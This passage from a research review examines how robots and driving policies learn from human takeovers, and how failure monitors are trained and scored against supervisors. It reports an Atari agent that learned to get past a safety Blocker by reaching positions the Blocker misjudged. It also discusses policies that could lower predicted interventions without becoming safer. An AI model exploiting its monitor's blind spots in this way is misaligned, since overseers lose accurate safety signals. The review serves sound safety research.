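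They then started the finished policy in simulation from positions on either side of the threshold. The car had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started below the threshold and 7.5 when it started above. It left the road 0.6 and 12.1 times per kilometre respectively. This is better evidence than most of this literature offers, because it counts collisions instead of agreement with a person. But the takeovers were used only to set the threshold. The situations were ranked by how much the networks disagreed, so the method treats a policy's uncertainty as the inverse of safety, as Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020) point out in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*. (Their own failure predictor adjusts its threshold according to whether a person agrees with its warnings.) The expert could also see every obstacle, so the test did not separate actual danger from the expert's alarm.

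On a real test car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and one road departure, and the behavioural cloning policy had one collision and six road departures. Kelly and colleagues warn that these runs were too few for statistical significance.

A policy trained only on recoveries may not learn to avoid the mistakes that make them necessary, as Spencer and colleagues show with a small example. A robot at a fork can go left, where the expert always takes over, or right, where the expert never does. HG-DAgger stores what the expert did after the robot went left. A policy that goes left every time and then copies the recovery perfectly has a training error of zero, so training does nothing to make it go right.

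Their own method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), also uses the time before the takeover:

1. The policy drives until the expert takes over, recovers and hands back control.
2. The developer labels most of the policy's own driving "good enough" and the last stretch before the takeover "bad". The expert's recovery supplies actions to copy.
3. A cost function $Q(s,a)$, which scores action $a$ in situation $s$, is fitted to all the data collected so far.
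4. The new policy picks the action with the lowest cost, and the cycle repeats.

The labels become constraints on the cost function:

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q(s,a) &\le B && \text{if the pair is good enough,}\\
Q(s,a) &> B && \text{if it is bad,}\\
Q(s,a_h) &< Q(s,a') && \text{for the expert's action } a_h \text{ and any other action } a'.
\end{aligned}
$$

The level $B$ is arbitrary, and Spencer and colleagues set it to zero. Each violated constraint adds a penalty proportional to the size of the violation. They assume that the expert takes over as soon as the robot stops being good enough, and at no other time. Any period without a takeover is therefore labeled as good enough, and these periods cover far more of the data than the takeovers do. They prove that the cost function can be learned from these good and bad labels alone, for instance from presses of an emergency stop.

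One experiment tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn in a corridor. The last 15 steps before each takeover, about three metres of driving, counted as bad. A car trained by behavioural cloning still hit the wall after 1,680 expert samples. HG-DAgger needed 223 samples to drive without collisions and EIL needed 311, but the HG-DAgger car weaved. Its jerkiness, a measure of how abruptly the steering changes, was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for a human driver.

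Spencer and colleagues told their expert to intervene over jerky steering as well as likely collisions, so the label partly reflected smoothness. But both trained cars drove closer to obstacles than the human driver, who kept an average distance of 0.68 metres, compared with 0.44 for the HG-DAgger car and 0.40 for the EIL car. A car trained on the absence of interventions only has to keep a distance its supervisor will tolerate, even if the supervisor would stay farther away when driving.

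The expert's habits also affected how well the policy learned. In simulation, an expert who intervened very readily prevented mistakes the policy could have learned from, while a very passive one gave it too little to learn from. In a racing game, Spencer and colleagues used a trained network as the expert, and it often scored similar-looking situations very differently. Both EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first and then stopped improving.

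### Moving the label backwards and forwards in time

EIL assumes that the expert reacts at once, and people don't. Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*, show a sequence of seven images from a driving simulator in which the car is already out of its lane in the first image. The expert takes over in the fourth. Bi and colleagues assume that a person intervenes when the perceived probability of a catastrophe passes a threshold, but that the intervention at time $t$ responds to the situation $k^*$ steps earlier. Nobody knows $k^*$, so they use an approximation called backtracking:

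1. Keep the last $M$ situations and actions in a queue while the policy drives.
2. When the expert takes over, assume that the action $M$ steps earlier was still acceptable.
3. Replace the actions in between with a gradual transition from that action to the expert's.
4. Train on the altered steps and the recovery, and ignore most of the uneventful driving.

Suppose the steering command was 0 four steps before the takeover and the expert then steers at −0.4. With even spacing, the three steps in between become −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, whatever the policy did. The new labels are what a driver might have done after noticing the problem earlier and responding gently, but nobody drove that way. If the danger appeared suddenly, as when a cyclist pulls out, there was nothing to respond to at those earlier steps.

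Bi and colleagues also split the policy into one part that predicts where the car should be $k$ steps later and another that chooses an action to get there. A late takeover briefly distorts the steering, but the car usually still ends up in the right place, so its later position is more reliable to learn from than the steering. A position too far ahead is hard to steer towards, and five steps, or 1.25 seconds, worked best.

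In a simulated town with 80 other vehicles, training began with 30 minutes of recorded driving and continued in 15-minute rounds. The policy that combined backtracking with the two-part design drove furthest before it needed an intervention. This distance is an imperfect measure of safety because it also rises when the car becomes less alarming. Bi and colleagues reduced this problem by having their expert intervene only for likely crashes and lane departures. The distance would track safety less closely in a company log where drivers also take over for comfort.

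A label can also move forwards. A robot that makes a mistake now will probably repeat it over the next few steps, but the takeover prevents it from reaching them, so no data about them exist. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, fill this gap with a forecast:

1. Before the robot acts, a forecasting model computes where it would go over the next $H$ steps if it kept repeating its proposed action.
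2. A screen shows this path to the supervisor, who intervenes if it ends in a crash or off the road.
3. At each of the first $L$ forecast situations, the training data record that the person's action $a_h$ is preferable to the robot's action $a_n$.
4. The policy trains on these preferences and also copies the person's recovery.

For a forecast situation $\tilde s_i$, the penalty on the policy $\pi$ is

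$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(a_h \mid \tilde s_i) - \beta \log \pi(a_n \mid \tilde s_i)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly a difference counts. The penalty shrinks as the policy gives the person's action a higher probability than the robot's. Nothing in it refers to harm. It would be the same for a takeover that prevented a crash and one that spared a passenger some discomfort.

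The method assumes that the person's correction would still be right in the forecast situations, which the person never visited. If a driver brakes for a cyclist, braking is probably still right half a second later, but after two seconds the car might be beside her and the driver would steer away instead. Cai and colleagues prove that the gap between the learned policy and the human's depends on how well the training situations match those the robot actually visits, how often the copied preferences are wrong, and how well the optimisation works. A longer $L$ covers more risky situations but makes the copied preferences less reliable. In driving and robot-arm simulations, with both simulated experts and real people, the method reached near-optimal policies with fewer demonstrations and less monitoring.

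The display also changes what the label means, because the supervisor now reacts to a forecast. A forecasting model with access to a roof sensor could alert the driver to the hidden cyclist, but without that access, a clear path on the screen might make the driver less careful.

### Treating an intervention as a penalty

The methods so far copy the person's actions at least in part, so a clumsy supervisor limits what they can achieve. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. A safety driver is right to slam on the brakes just before a collision, but the car should learn to avoid getting into that position rather than learn to slam on the brakes.

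RLIF uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. The policy acts until a person intervenes. The action just before the intervention gets a reward of −1, and every other action gets 0. The policy then trains on all the data, including the person's actions, and the cycle repeats. Because later rewards count, the policy also learns to avoid actions that lead to an intervention several steps later.

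Luo and colleagues needed simulated supervisors for most of their experiments, so they had to state when a supervisor steps in:

$$P(\text{intervention} \mid s) =
\begin{cases}
\beta & \text{if } Q^{\text{ref}}(s, \pi^{\text{exp}}(s)) > Q^{\text{ref}}(s, \pi(s)) + \delta,\\
1-\beta & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}$$

Here $\pi$ is the robot's policy, $\pi^{\text{exp}}$ is what the supervisor would do, and $Q^{\text{ref}}$ is the supervisor's judgement of how good an action is. $\beta$ is now a probability, typically 0.95. At that value, the supervisor steps in 95% of the time when the robot's action looks worse than the supervisor's own by more than the margin $\delta$, and 5% of the time otherwise. These error rates are the same in every situation, which is one of the conditions under which noisy labels still rank situations correctly. Real supervisors have blind spots, which this model includes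 only if they are in $Q^{\text{ref}}$.

The rule separates skill from judgement, so Luo and colleagues could vary each independently. In one task a simulated two-legged robot has to walk, and in the other a simulated one-legged robot has to hop. In the table, 100 is the score of a very good policy for the task, and the second column gives the supervisor's own score.

| Task | Supervisor's skill | HG-DAgger | RLIF, interventions by the rule | RLIF, interventions at random |
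|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 20 | 12 | 103 | 19 |
| Walking | 110 | 54 | 109 | 107 |
| Hopping | 15 | 25 | 108 | 75 |
| Hopping | 40 | 41 | 108 | 104 |

RLIF almost completely overcomes a supervisor's poor skill: one who can barely hop can still train an excellent hopping policy by intervening at the right moments. But in the last column, where a supervisor of middling skill intervened at random, the hopping policy still scored 104, although the timing of the penalties contained no information about its mistakes. Training had started with 50 recorded runs by an expert policy, which probably account for much of that score. A high final score is therefore weak evidence that the policy learned anything from the timing of interventions.

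Poor judgement lowered scores far more. Luo and colleagues repeated the walking task with worse versions of $Q^{\text{ref}}$, trained on data from weaker policies. For the supervisor with a skill of 20, the final score fell from 103 with the best judgement to 67 with a middling one and 34 with the worst. A skill of 110 only partly made up for poor judgement, with scores of 109, 86 and 79, though the last varied widely between runs. So the policy can learn to drive better than its supervisor, but it still depends on the supervisor's sense of when something is wrong. If the supervisor misses hazards behind parked vans, RLIF has no signal from which to learn about them.

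Real people also supplied useful penalties. A robot arm learned to push a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, succeeding in all 20 test trials after six training rounds that took about 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding in 95% of trials after seven rounds. In both tasks the operator could see nearly everything that mattered, and failure meant that the peg missed the hole or the cloth stayed folded.

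### Modelling the supervisor

RLIF needs a rule for when people intervene only in order to simulate them. Korkmaz and Bıyık build such a rule into the training itself. Their method, MILE, uses the rule from the theory section, which compares the value of the person's own action with that of the action they expect from the robot. Nobody can observe those values directly, so Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the person picks better actions more often, in a specific way:

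$$\pi_h(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}.$$

The denominator is the same for every action, so it cancels when two actions are compared:

$$\ln \pi_h(a \mid s) - \ln \pi_h(a' \mid s) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a').$$

A network that predicts the person's actions also supplies the value differences that trigger interventions, so MILE doesn't need a separate reward. MILE trains two networks together. One becomes the robot's policy, and the other, which is discarded after training, represents what the person expects the robot to do. Half of the training score depends on predicting whether the person intervenes at each moment, and half on predicting what they do when they intervene.

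Here, the lack of an intervention is interpreted more realistically than in EIL, as weaker evidence that the robot is acting well. It suggests only that the robot's expected action wasn't bad enough to justify the effort of stepping in.

In four simulated tasks with 15 training runs each, MILE scored best or tied for best. But the simulated supervisors followed the same intervention rule that MILE assumes, which gave it an advantage over the other methods. A more convincing test used a real robot arm and a real person. The arm had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole, which its initial policy could not do. After four rounds of three runs each, the arm trained with MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while the other methods improved little.

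Korkmaz and Bıyık also tested the intervention model itself, which is unusual. Ten participants supervised the arm and intervened 30–40% of the time, so a model that always predicted "no intervention" would have been right 60–70% of the time. MILE's model predicted their interventions better than that, and better than an ordinary neural network trained on earlier rounds. This is direct evidence that a model can learn what alarms a supervisor. Korkmaz and Bıyık note that the model's predictions depend only on the present moment, while people often wait to see whether a robot will recover. They also note that the model assumes people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do.

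A model of the supervisor can also decide when to ask for help. The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), the robot-gated method from Cai and colleagues introduced earlier, trains its score on targets for the expert's and the robot's actions. Training also pulls each moment's score towards a discounted version of the highest score available at the next moment, so a high score spreads back to the steps that lead up to it. The robot requests help when its score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores from its own logged moments, and it resumes control once its action is close enough to the expert's. Because this cut-off is relative, it picks out the moments when the robot differs most from the expert, whether or not any of them is dangerous.

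Cai and colleagues gave each method 2,000 steps of an expert's attention in a driving simulator. AIM then completed 82% of test drives, close to the expert's 84%. HG-DAgger completed 61%. *ThriftyDAgger*, which requests help based on novelty and estimated risk, completed 58%. Without the term that spreads scores backwards, AIM completed 57%. In a simpler four-room navigation task, AIM succeeded 63% of the time and *ThriftyDAgger* 42%.

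The experts in these experiments were trained networks that intervened whenever the robot's action differed too much from their own. Cai and colleagues also report that AIM learned to match the expert faster than other robot-gated methods in "safety-critical" moments, which they define as those in which the expert brakes suddenly or turns sharply. This definition excludes hazards that the expert fails to react to, so the result can show only that the robot agrees with its expert when the expert brakes or turns this way.

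### Corrections in large-scale training

Physical Intelligence used corrections on a larger scale in 2025 to train π\*0.6, a general-purpose policy that controls robots from camera images and written instructions. Its training method, RECAP, combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by remote operators. A separate network, trained on successful and failed attempts, estimates how far the robot is from finishing its task. RECAP marks an action as good if it does better than this network predicted, and as bad otherwise. The policy trains on both kinds of action with the mark as an extra input, and the developer sets the mark to "good" when the robot is working.

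RECAP always labels operators' corrections as good. This assumes that operators correct well, but the logs that Teegavarapu and colleagues scored show that they don't always. RECAP still more than doubled the robot's output on some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures. The tasks included folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso.

RECAP estimates progress from how attempts ended, so it does not need a theory of what alarmed the operator. This works for tasks that a robot can safely fail many times. Even then, when an operator rescues an attempt, we do not know how it would have ended without the rescue.

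### Why a better policy may not have learned danger

The methods differ most in how they handle a danger that nobody noticed, such as the cyclist behind the parked van.

| Method | What an intervention means | How training treats an unnoticed danger |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Bad state | Leaves it out |
| EIL | Bad state and bad action | Labels it good enough |
| Backtracking | Bad state, noticed late | Mostly leaves it out |
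| RLIF | Bad action | Gives it a reward of 0, the same as safe driving |
| MILE | Lower value than the person's own action | Counts it as mild approval of the robot's action |
| Predictive preference learning | Preference for the person's action, now and shortly afterwards | Leaves it out |
| AIM | Action too different from the expert's | Gives it no label of its own |
| RECAP | A good action to copy | Lowers the estimate of progress if the attempt fails |

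Of these methods, only RECAP has a training signal that depends on what happened next. In the others, a crash adds to the training signal only if somebody intervened or the developer labels it separately.

A policy trained in this way can still become much safer, even though it learns only what the supervisor disliked. Take the 10,000 moments from the theory section, where the supervisor intervened in 80 of 100 dangerous moments and in 300 harmless ones. Suppose the policy learns to avoid everything that made the supervisor step in, without getting into new kinds of trouble. Testing would then show interventions falling from 380 to zero and dangerous moments falling from 100 to 20.

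Suppose another policy learns only to avoid danger. It eliminates all 100 dangerous moments, but the supervisor still intervenes in the 300 harmless ones. Interventions fall by only 21%, while the first policy looks perfect by that measure. A developer who chose between them by counting interventions would pick the first policy, which still causes 20 accidents. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) make a related point about robots that ask for help: fewer interventions may save money, but a robot that goes without help it needs can become less safe.

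Counting completed tasks is a better test, because a crash usually ends the task. But most of the supervisors in these simulations were programs that applied a fixed rule at every step, so fatigue and distraction could not affect them. The human supervisors mostly watched a small workspace that they could see clearly. There was little opportunity for a supervisor's alarm to differ from the actual danger, so a policy that had learned either one would have scored well.

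A policy can also avoid danger without estimating it. A car that always keeps 1.5 metres from cyclists will rarely hit one, even if it has no representation of a collision. It outputs a steering angle and a speed, and a passenger cannot tell from these whether harm is coming.

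## Experiments that train a failure warning from human interventions

Unlike a policy, a warning system outputs an estimate of risk, so researchers can check it against what happens next. The meaning of a good score depends on whether they count takeovers or harm. A perfect copy of the supervisor, like the one in the example of the 10,000 moments, gets a perfect score when researchers count takeovers. They would find its errors if they counted harm, but most experiments with robots count interventions.

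### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In a video game, researchers can count harm directly. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, trained a warning on human blocks in three Atari games and defined one event in each as a catastrophe. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level. The procedure had three stages:

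1. An agent, meaning a program that learns by playing, starts the game from scratch at reduced speed. For about 4.5 hours, a person watches every frame. When the agent proposes an action that would cause a catastrophe, the person blocks it and substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty.
2. The researchers train an image classifier, the Blocker, on the recorded frames. Its inputs are the screen and the agent's proposed action, and its target is whether the person blocked that action.
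3. The person leaves, and the Blocker intercepts actions for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker in place, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell by 98%, from one in every 200 frames to one in every 10,000. Agents play the game for millions of frames, though, so they still died many times.

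These are counts of real events in the game, so they show that a classifier trained only on human blocks can prevent harm. They don't show whether the classifier detects danger or copies the overseer, because the overseer's judgments hardly differed from the actual danger. The overseer could see the whole screen, and Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that a person could recognise and prevent at the last moment. A lost point in Pong would have been a harder case, since the decisive error often comes hundreds of frames earlier.

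The experiment also measured missed dangers much more strictly than false alarms. Saunders and colleagues wanted the Blocker to miss nothing, so they set the alarm threshold very low and raised it until the agent could learn the game. A Blocker that stopped many harmless moves would pass this test as long as the agent could still score points.

Saunders and colleagues tested whether the penalties alone could teach the agent to avoid catastrophes, which would make a separate warning unnecessary. They continued the penalties but stopped the blocking. The agents had far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate never settled at zero. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. An agent that has stopped running into a danger gets no more examples of it, and further training gradually overwrites what it learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability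 it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. When the researchers stopped the agent's learning and made it always choose its most probable action, it attempted no catastrophes.

### A robot monitor scored against its supervisor

Robots don't operate inside a game engine that can count every harmful event, so their developers usually need a person to say when something went wrong. Liu and colleagues used human interventions for this purpose. Their monitor consists of several networks that share one latent space. An encoder turns camera images and the robot's joint positions into a latent state. The policy chooses an action from that state, and a world model predicts the next latent state. By alternating between the policy and the world model, the system can simulate what the robot would do next without moving it.

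The failure classifier sorts latent states into three classes. States just before an intervention count as failures, states during an intervention are a separate class, and all other states count as normal. Liu and colleagues chose three classes because interventions and failures often happen in similar states. For example, a gripper holding a nut askew above its peg looks much the same just before and just after a person takes control. With only two classes, a developer would have to label the state just after the takeover as normal or as a failure, or leave it out.

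While the robot works, the monitor decides at each step whether to call a person:

1. It generates 200 imagined futures, each ten steps long.
2. It measures how far these futures are from the nearest states in the human demonstrations. If the average distance exceeds 0.06, it calls the person, because the robot is heading into unfamiliar territory.
3. Otherwise, it averages the classifier's failure score over the futures and marks the current step as risky if the average exceeds 0.6.
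4. It calls the person if at least five of the last ten steps were risky.

The last rule suppresses brief false alarms, but it also delays any classifier-based alarm until at least the fifth risky step, which uses up much of a ten-step look-ahead.

Liu and colleagues tested the monitor on two simulated tasks and two with a real robot arm. They measured how often the robot completed its task when a person helped whenever the monitor raised an alarm, and how closely the alarms matched the interventions of a person who watched the whole time. The overlap score is the number of time steps that both the monitor and the person marked, divided by the number that either marked, so 1 is perfect agreement.

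| Task | Success in round three | Best other monitor | Overlap with the person | Best other monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 100.0% | 88.1% | 0.279 | 0.153 |
| Threading (simulated) | 98.7% | 80.0% | 0.317 | 0.078 |
| Coffee pod packing (real) | 92.5% | 57.5% | 0.205 | 0.103 |
| Gear assembly (real) | 82.9% | 70.0% | 0.255 | 0.197 |

The success rates are the better evidence because they measure completed tasks. Liu and colleagues also kept the number of interventions similar across methods, so their monitor's advantage didn't come from more frequent requests for help. But the success rates reflect the combined performance of the robot, the monitor and the person, and an alert person can compensate for an imprecise alarm. The intervention labels also don't explain all of the improvement, because the distance check in step 2 uses only demonstrations, and in the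 simulated tasks the full monitor did better than either the distance check or the classifier alone.

The overlap scores are weaker evidence about failure. Liu and colleagues describe the person's marks as human-labelled failures, but the marks are interventions, and nobody tested whether the robot would have failed if left to continue. The scores therefore measure agreement with the person. They also favour Liu and colleagues' classifier, the only monitor compared that learned from interventions. One person supervised each task, so the classifier could score higher by learning that person's habits.

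Even with this advantage, the overlap was modest. If the alarms and interventions had the same total length, an overlap of 0.317 would mean that they shared 48% of their time steps, and 0.205 would mean 34%. Some of the mismatch could be desirable, because an alarm that sounds well before the person reacts lowers the score just as a late one does. The second measure, the average distance between alarms and the nearest interventions, also does not distinguish early alarms from late ones. It ranged from 23.5 steps for gear assembly to 89.1 for nut assembly.

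A developer can avoid relying on the person's judgement by letting the robot finish. *EqC* (2026), a method for detecting failures while a robot works, takes its labels only from task outcomes. It treats a failed run as one where someone should have intervened and a successful run as one where nobody needed to. An alarm raised just because a scene looks unfamiliar therefore counts against the monitor if the robot goes on to succeed. However, the robot has to fail many times without help, and the outcome of a run does not show when the run started to go wrong.

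### Takeover labels for a sandwich robot

Sa and colleagues combined hand-marked mistakes with takeovers. For their sandwich robot, annotators first marked the interval of each mistake in the recordings. Hand-marking is slow, and the takeover log could supply similar intervals without it. Their model, ValueFormer, takes the last eight seconds of camera images and joint positions as input, because the arms constantly move in and out of view and one frame can't show whether a movement has gone wrong. It outputs a smooth estimate of progress on the sandwich and a separate probability that a mistake is under way.

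Sa and colleagues tested the takeover labels using 134 supervised runs with 333 takeovers, and held out 24 runs. They trained one model on hand-marked mistakes alone and another on hand-marked mistakes and takeovers, with the same settings. For each model, they set the alarm level so that 5% of the frames labelled harmless would trigger it, which allows nearly four seconds of false alarms in a typical 73-second run.

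| Measure on held-out runs | Hand-marked mistakes only | With takeovers added |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| AUC | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Flagged before the takeover | 35% | 95% |
| Median lead time | 1.2 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

Average precision summarises what share of the warnings are correct as the alarm threshold is lowered to catch more mistakes. Sa and colleagues trained 48 versions with takeover labels and 6 without. The worst of the 48 had a higher average precision than the best of the 6, so the improvement did not depend on one particular setting.

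However, the held-out labels also came from takeovers, as Sa and colleagues acknowledge. The 95% is therefore the share of takeovers that the model flagged in advance, and the detection rate could be lower for mistakes the operator overlooked. The appendix gives only one score on hand-marked data, a mean squared error of about 0.001 for both models. That score shows no gain from the takeover labels and does not measure how many hand-marked mistakes either model detected.

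The large gap between the two models could have at least two explanations. Hand-marked mistakes may have been too scarce, since the data included only 88 failed runs of the robot working alone. In that case, the takeovers supplied more examples of mistakes. Alternatively, an annotator calmly reviewing a recording may mark different moments from those at which an operator takes over. The takeover labels would then have taught the model to predict when the operator takes over, at the expense of predicting mistakes. Scoring both models on a large set of independently marked failures would help distinguish these explanations.

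Sa and colleagues consider the lead time free of this circularity because the start of a takeover is taken directly from the log. The lead time does show that the model can raise an alarm before the operator takes over, but training encouraged early alarms because the labels for mistakes started 1.5 seconds before each takeover. They also report that the predictions lag the true failure by several seconds, so an alarm can come after the mistake and still precede the takeover. That delay may be acceptable when the mistake is a misplaced slice of cheese, but a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second.

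Sa and colleagues also ran a test that used outcomes, in which they retrained the robot's policy using ValueFormer to decide how much weight to give each recorded frame. The robot then completed 17 of 20 sandwiches, compared with 14 of 20 for a policy that used only the takeover flag to weight the frames. That difference could easily be due to chance. The retrained policies also stopped picking up ingredients they had already placed, an error that had occurred four times in the comparison runs.

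### Choosing the frames that count as danger

The data record when a takeover starts, but not when the trouble that caused it began. If the operator of the sandwich robot takes control 20 seconds into a run, Sa and colleagues label the frames up to 15 seconds as good and leave out those from 15 to 18.5 seconds. They label the frames from 18.5 to 23 seconds as a mistake and all later frames as good.

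How well this works depends on how quickly the operator reacted:

| Trouble begins | Operator's delay | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds | One second of healthy operation counts as a mistake |
| 16 seconds | 4 seconds | The first 2.5 seconds of trouble are left out |
| 8 seconds | 12 seconds | Seven seconds of trouble count as good |

The excluded stretch protects against moderately slow reactions, but not against fast ones or operators who wait to see whether the robot recovers. A longer exclusion would cover more of these cases, but it would leave the model without a training target for even more of the time before the takeover, when a warning is most useful.

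An annotator can instead record the uncertainty about when a failure began. In *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot ran without help until it failed. An annotator then marked the earliest frame at which the failure might have begun and a second frame, usually 10 to 40 frames later, by which it had certainly happened. The researchers restored the simulation to randomly chosen frames within that interval, and a person took over from there.

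Li and colleagues designed this procedure to collect corrections for training policies, but it has two properties that are useful for warnings. The takeover times were drawn at random, so they don't reflect when anyone became alarmed. The robot had also already failed without help, so the outcome without a takeover is known. The person completed the task in 88.8% of attempts, so a warning at the onset of failure would usually have come in time in these simulated tasks. A single annotator marked all the intervals, so the study doesn't show how closely two people would agree on when a failure began.

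Labelling every frame of a failed run as bad causes a different problem, because the model has to give the first minute a low score even when it looks exactly like the first minute of a successful run. For the progress estimate, Sa and colleagues instead let the target rise as in a successful run until the stage at which the robot failed, then fall gradually. This target was the easiest to learn of the five they compared, with a validation loss about a quarter of the others'. Each model's loss was measured against its own target, so the result does not show that this target was also the most accurate.

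Dangerous frames are also rare, whichever frames a developer labels as dangerous. In the 10,000-moment example, a model that never predicted an intervention would be right 96.2% of the time. Developers therefore give the rare class more weight. Saunders and colleagues gave blocked and permitted actions equal total weight in Space Invaders and Road Runner, and Liu and colleagues sampled their three classes evenly. Sa and colleagues, whose data contained about 5% mistake frames, reduced the weight of good frames to as little as a tenth. They also drew only 20% of their training frames from takeover labels, which they considered noisier than hand-marked ones.

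Extra weight changes what the model's output means. If each intervention counts $w$ times as much as a moment without one, the average penalty becomes

$$L(q) = -w\,a(x)\log q - (1-a(x))\log(1-q),$$

and the lowest penalty is at

$$q = \frac{w\,a(x)}{w\,a(x) + 1 - a(x)}.$$

This output still rises with $a(x)$, so the ranking of moments stays the same, but it is no longer the probability of an intervention, let alone of harm. In the example, giving both classes equal total weight requires $w = 9{,}620/380 \approx 25.3$. A moment with a 1% chance of an intervention then gets an output of 20%, and a moment with the average chance of 3.8% gets 50%. An alarm level such as 0.6 in a balanced model therefore does not mean a 60% chance of failure, and developers have to find a suitable level by testing.

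### Warnings for a policy that changes

The theory section wrote danger as $d(x)$, but the danger at a given moment depends on what the robot will do next. For a policy $\pi$, a more complete expression is

$$d_\pi(x) = P(\text{harm follows if } \pi \text{ stays in control} \mid x).$$

A warning trained on takeovers from one policy can become inaccurate when the developer replaces that policy. The new policy may reach situations that the old one never did. It may also handle familiar situations better or worse than the old one, so the same images should now produce a different warning.

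Saunders and colleagues saw the first kind of failure in Road Runner. Agents in this game tend to learn to die at the right moment so that they repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and the death rate stayed very low for a long time. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably missed the danger because this position looked unlike its training examples. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight.

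The agent tried actions partly at random, and training reinforced whatever earned points, including any fatal move that the Blocker let through. The agent could therefore learn to get past the Blocker without any intent to deceive it. Saunders and colleagues compare this process to a random search for inputs that fool the classifier.

The researchers spent only 20 minutes looking for mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 training frames, then corrected them and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A modest number of wrong labels had apparently left a weakness that the agent could exploit, which is consistent with the theoretical argument that systematic labelling errors do lasting damage.

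The Pong Blocker, by contrast, blocked every catastrophe when Saunders and colleagues applied it to agents with different designs, and even to one that they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The danger in Pong is a position on the screen, so a new agent can't create an unfamiliar version of it, whereas dangerous traffic situations are much more varied.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, trained a policy directly on the output of a takeover predictor. They worked with a robot hand whose operator took control by pressing a pedal. One part of their world model predicts the probability $\hat p$ that the pedal will be down at the next step. The policy then trains partly to increase

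$$J = \hat r - \hat d - 0.4\,\hat p - u,$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $\hat d$ is the predicted probability that the attempt will end, and $u$ is the disagreement among five copies of the network that predicts the next latent state. The policy thus learns to stay away from situations in which the operator would probably take over.

Yin and colleagues describe $\hat p$ as a prediction of the operator's behaviour, which reflects habit and limited attention as well as real risk. They therefore kept it out of the robot's reward and out of the network that estimates long-term value, where the operator's quirks would affect the estimates for many earlier steps. They allowed the operator to press the pedal only if the robot was about to leave its permitted workspace, or if it had dropped the object or visibly lost its grip while the object was still within reach. This rule ties the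 labels to physical events and leaves little room for distaste or nervousness, although a takeover after a drop marks a failure that has already happened.

In tests without human help, the robot hand succeeded 15 to 30 percentage points more often than with the best comparison method. It grasped an irregular LEGO object in 29 of 30 attempts, compared with 23 of 30 for a version without the world model. These are real task outcomes, but they test the whole system. To isolate the takeover prediction, Yin and colleagues removed only the $0.4\,\hat p$ term and found that the operator's interventions declined more slowly without it. The same operator ran all the versions and knew which one was active, so this result depends on how consistently that person followed the rule.

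This method could have the same weakness that the Road Runner agent exploited. A policy trained to lower $\hat p$ can succeed either by avoiding danger or by finding situations where the prediction is wrongly low. Yin and colleagues reduce the influence of $J$ wherever the five networks disagree, which should help in unfamiliar situations. It would not help with a familiar danger that the operator routinely overlooked, because the networks would not disagree about it.

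A warning can also become outdated when the policy improves, even if the situations stay the same. Cai and colleagues give the example of a curve in a driving simulator, where an alarm with a fixed threshold for disagreement among networks kept requesting help even after the car had learned to take the curve safely. Their own score avoids this because training keeps comparing the current policy with the expert's recorded actions, so requests decline as the policy improves. The method assumes that the expert is correct, so the experiment did not test what happens when a policy comes to match a supervisor's mistakes.

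After every round, Liu and colleagues retrained their monitor on the data from all rounds up to that point. This keeps rare failures in the training set, but a situation the first version of the robot couldn't handle stays labelled as a failure even after a later version can handle it. In a follow-up, *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the same group updated each task's failure classifier using only the interventions from the latest round, so that it would reflect what people currently considered risky. They also relaxed the threshold for unfamiliar situations as interventions became rarer.

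The follow-up covered 12 simulated tasks and 10 real ones over three rounds, with five operators. Robots and people working together succeeded more than 95% of the time. The robots' performance when working alone also improved, by 13% in simulation and 45% in the real world. The researchers again tested the alarms by comparing them with an operator's interventions.

Relaxing a threshold when the intervention rate falls is risky, because the rate can fall when supervisors grow tired or trust the robot too much, as well as when the robot improves. It would also fall if the monitor missed dangers, because after the first round people watched only when an alarm sounded. The lower rate would then relax the threshold further. A developer could check for this by having someone watch a random sample of runs from start to finish.

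Such checks become expensive as robots improve, because failures become rare. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person needs to label enough examples as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N,$$

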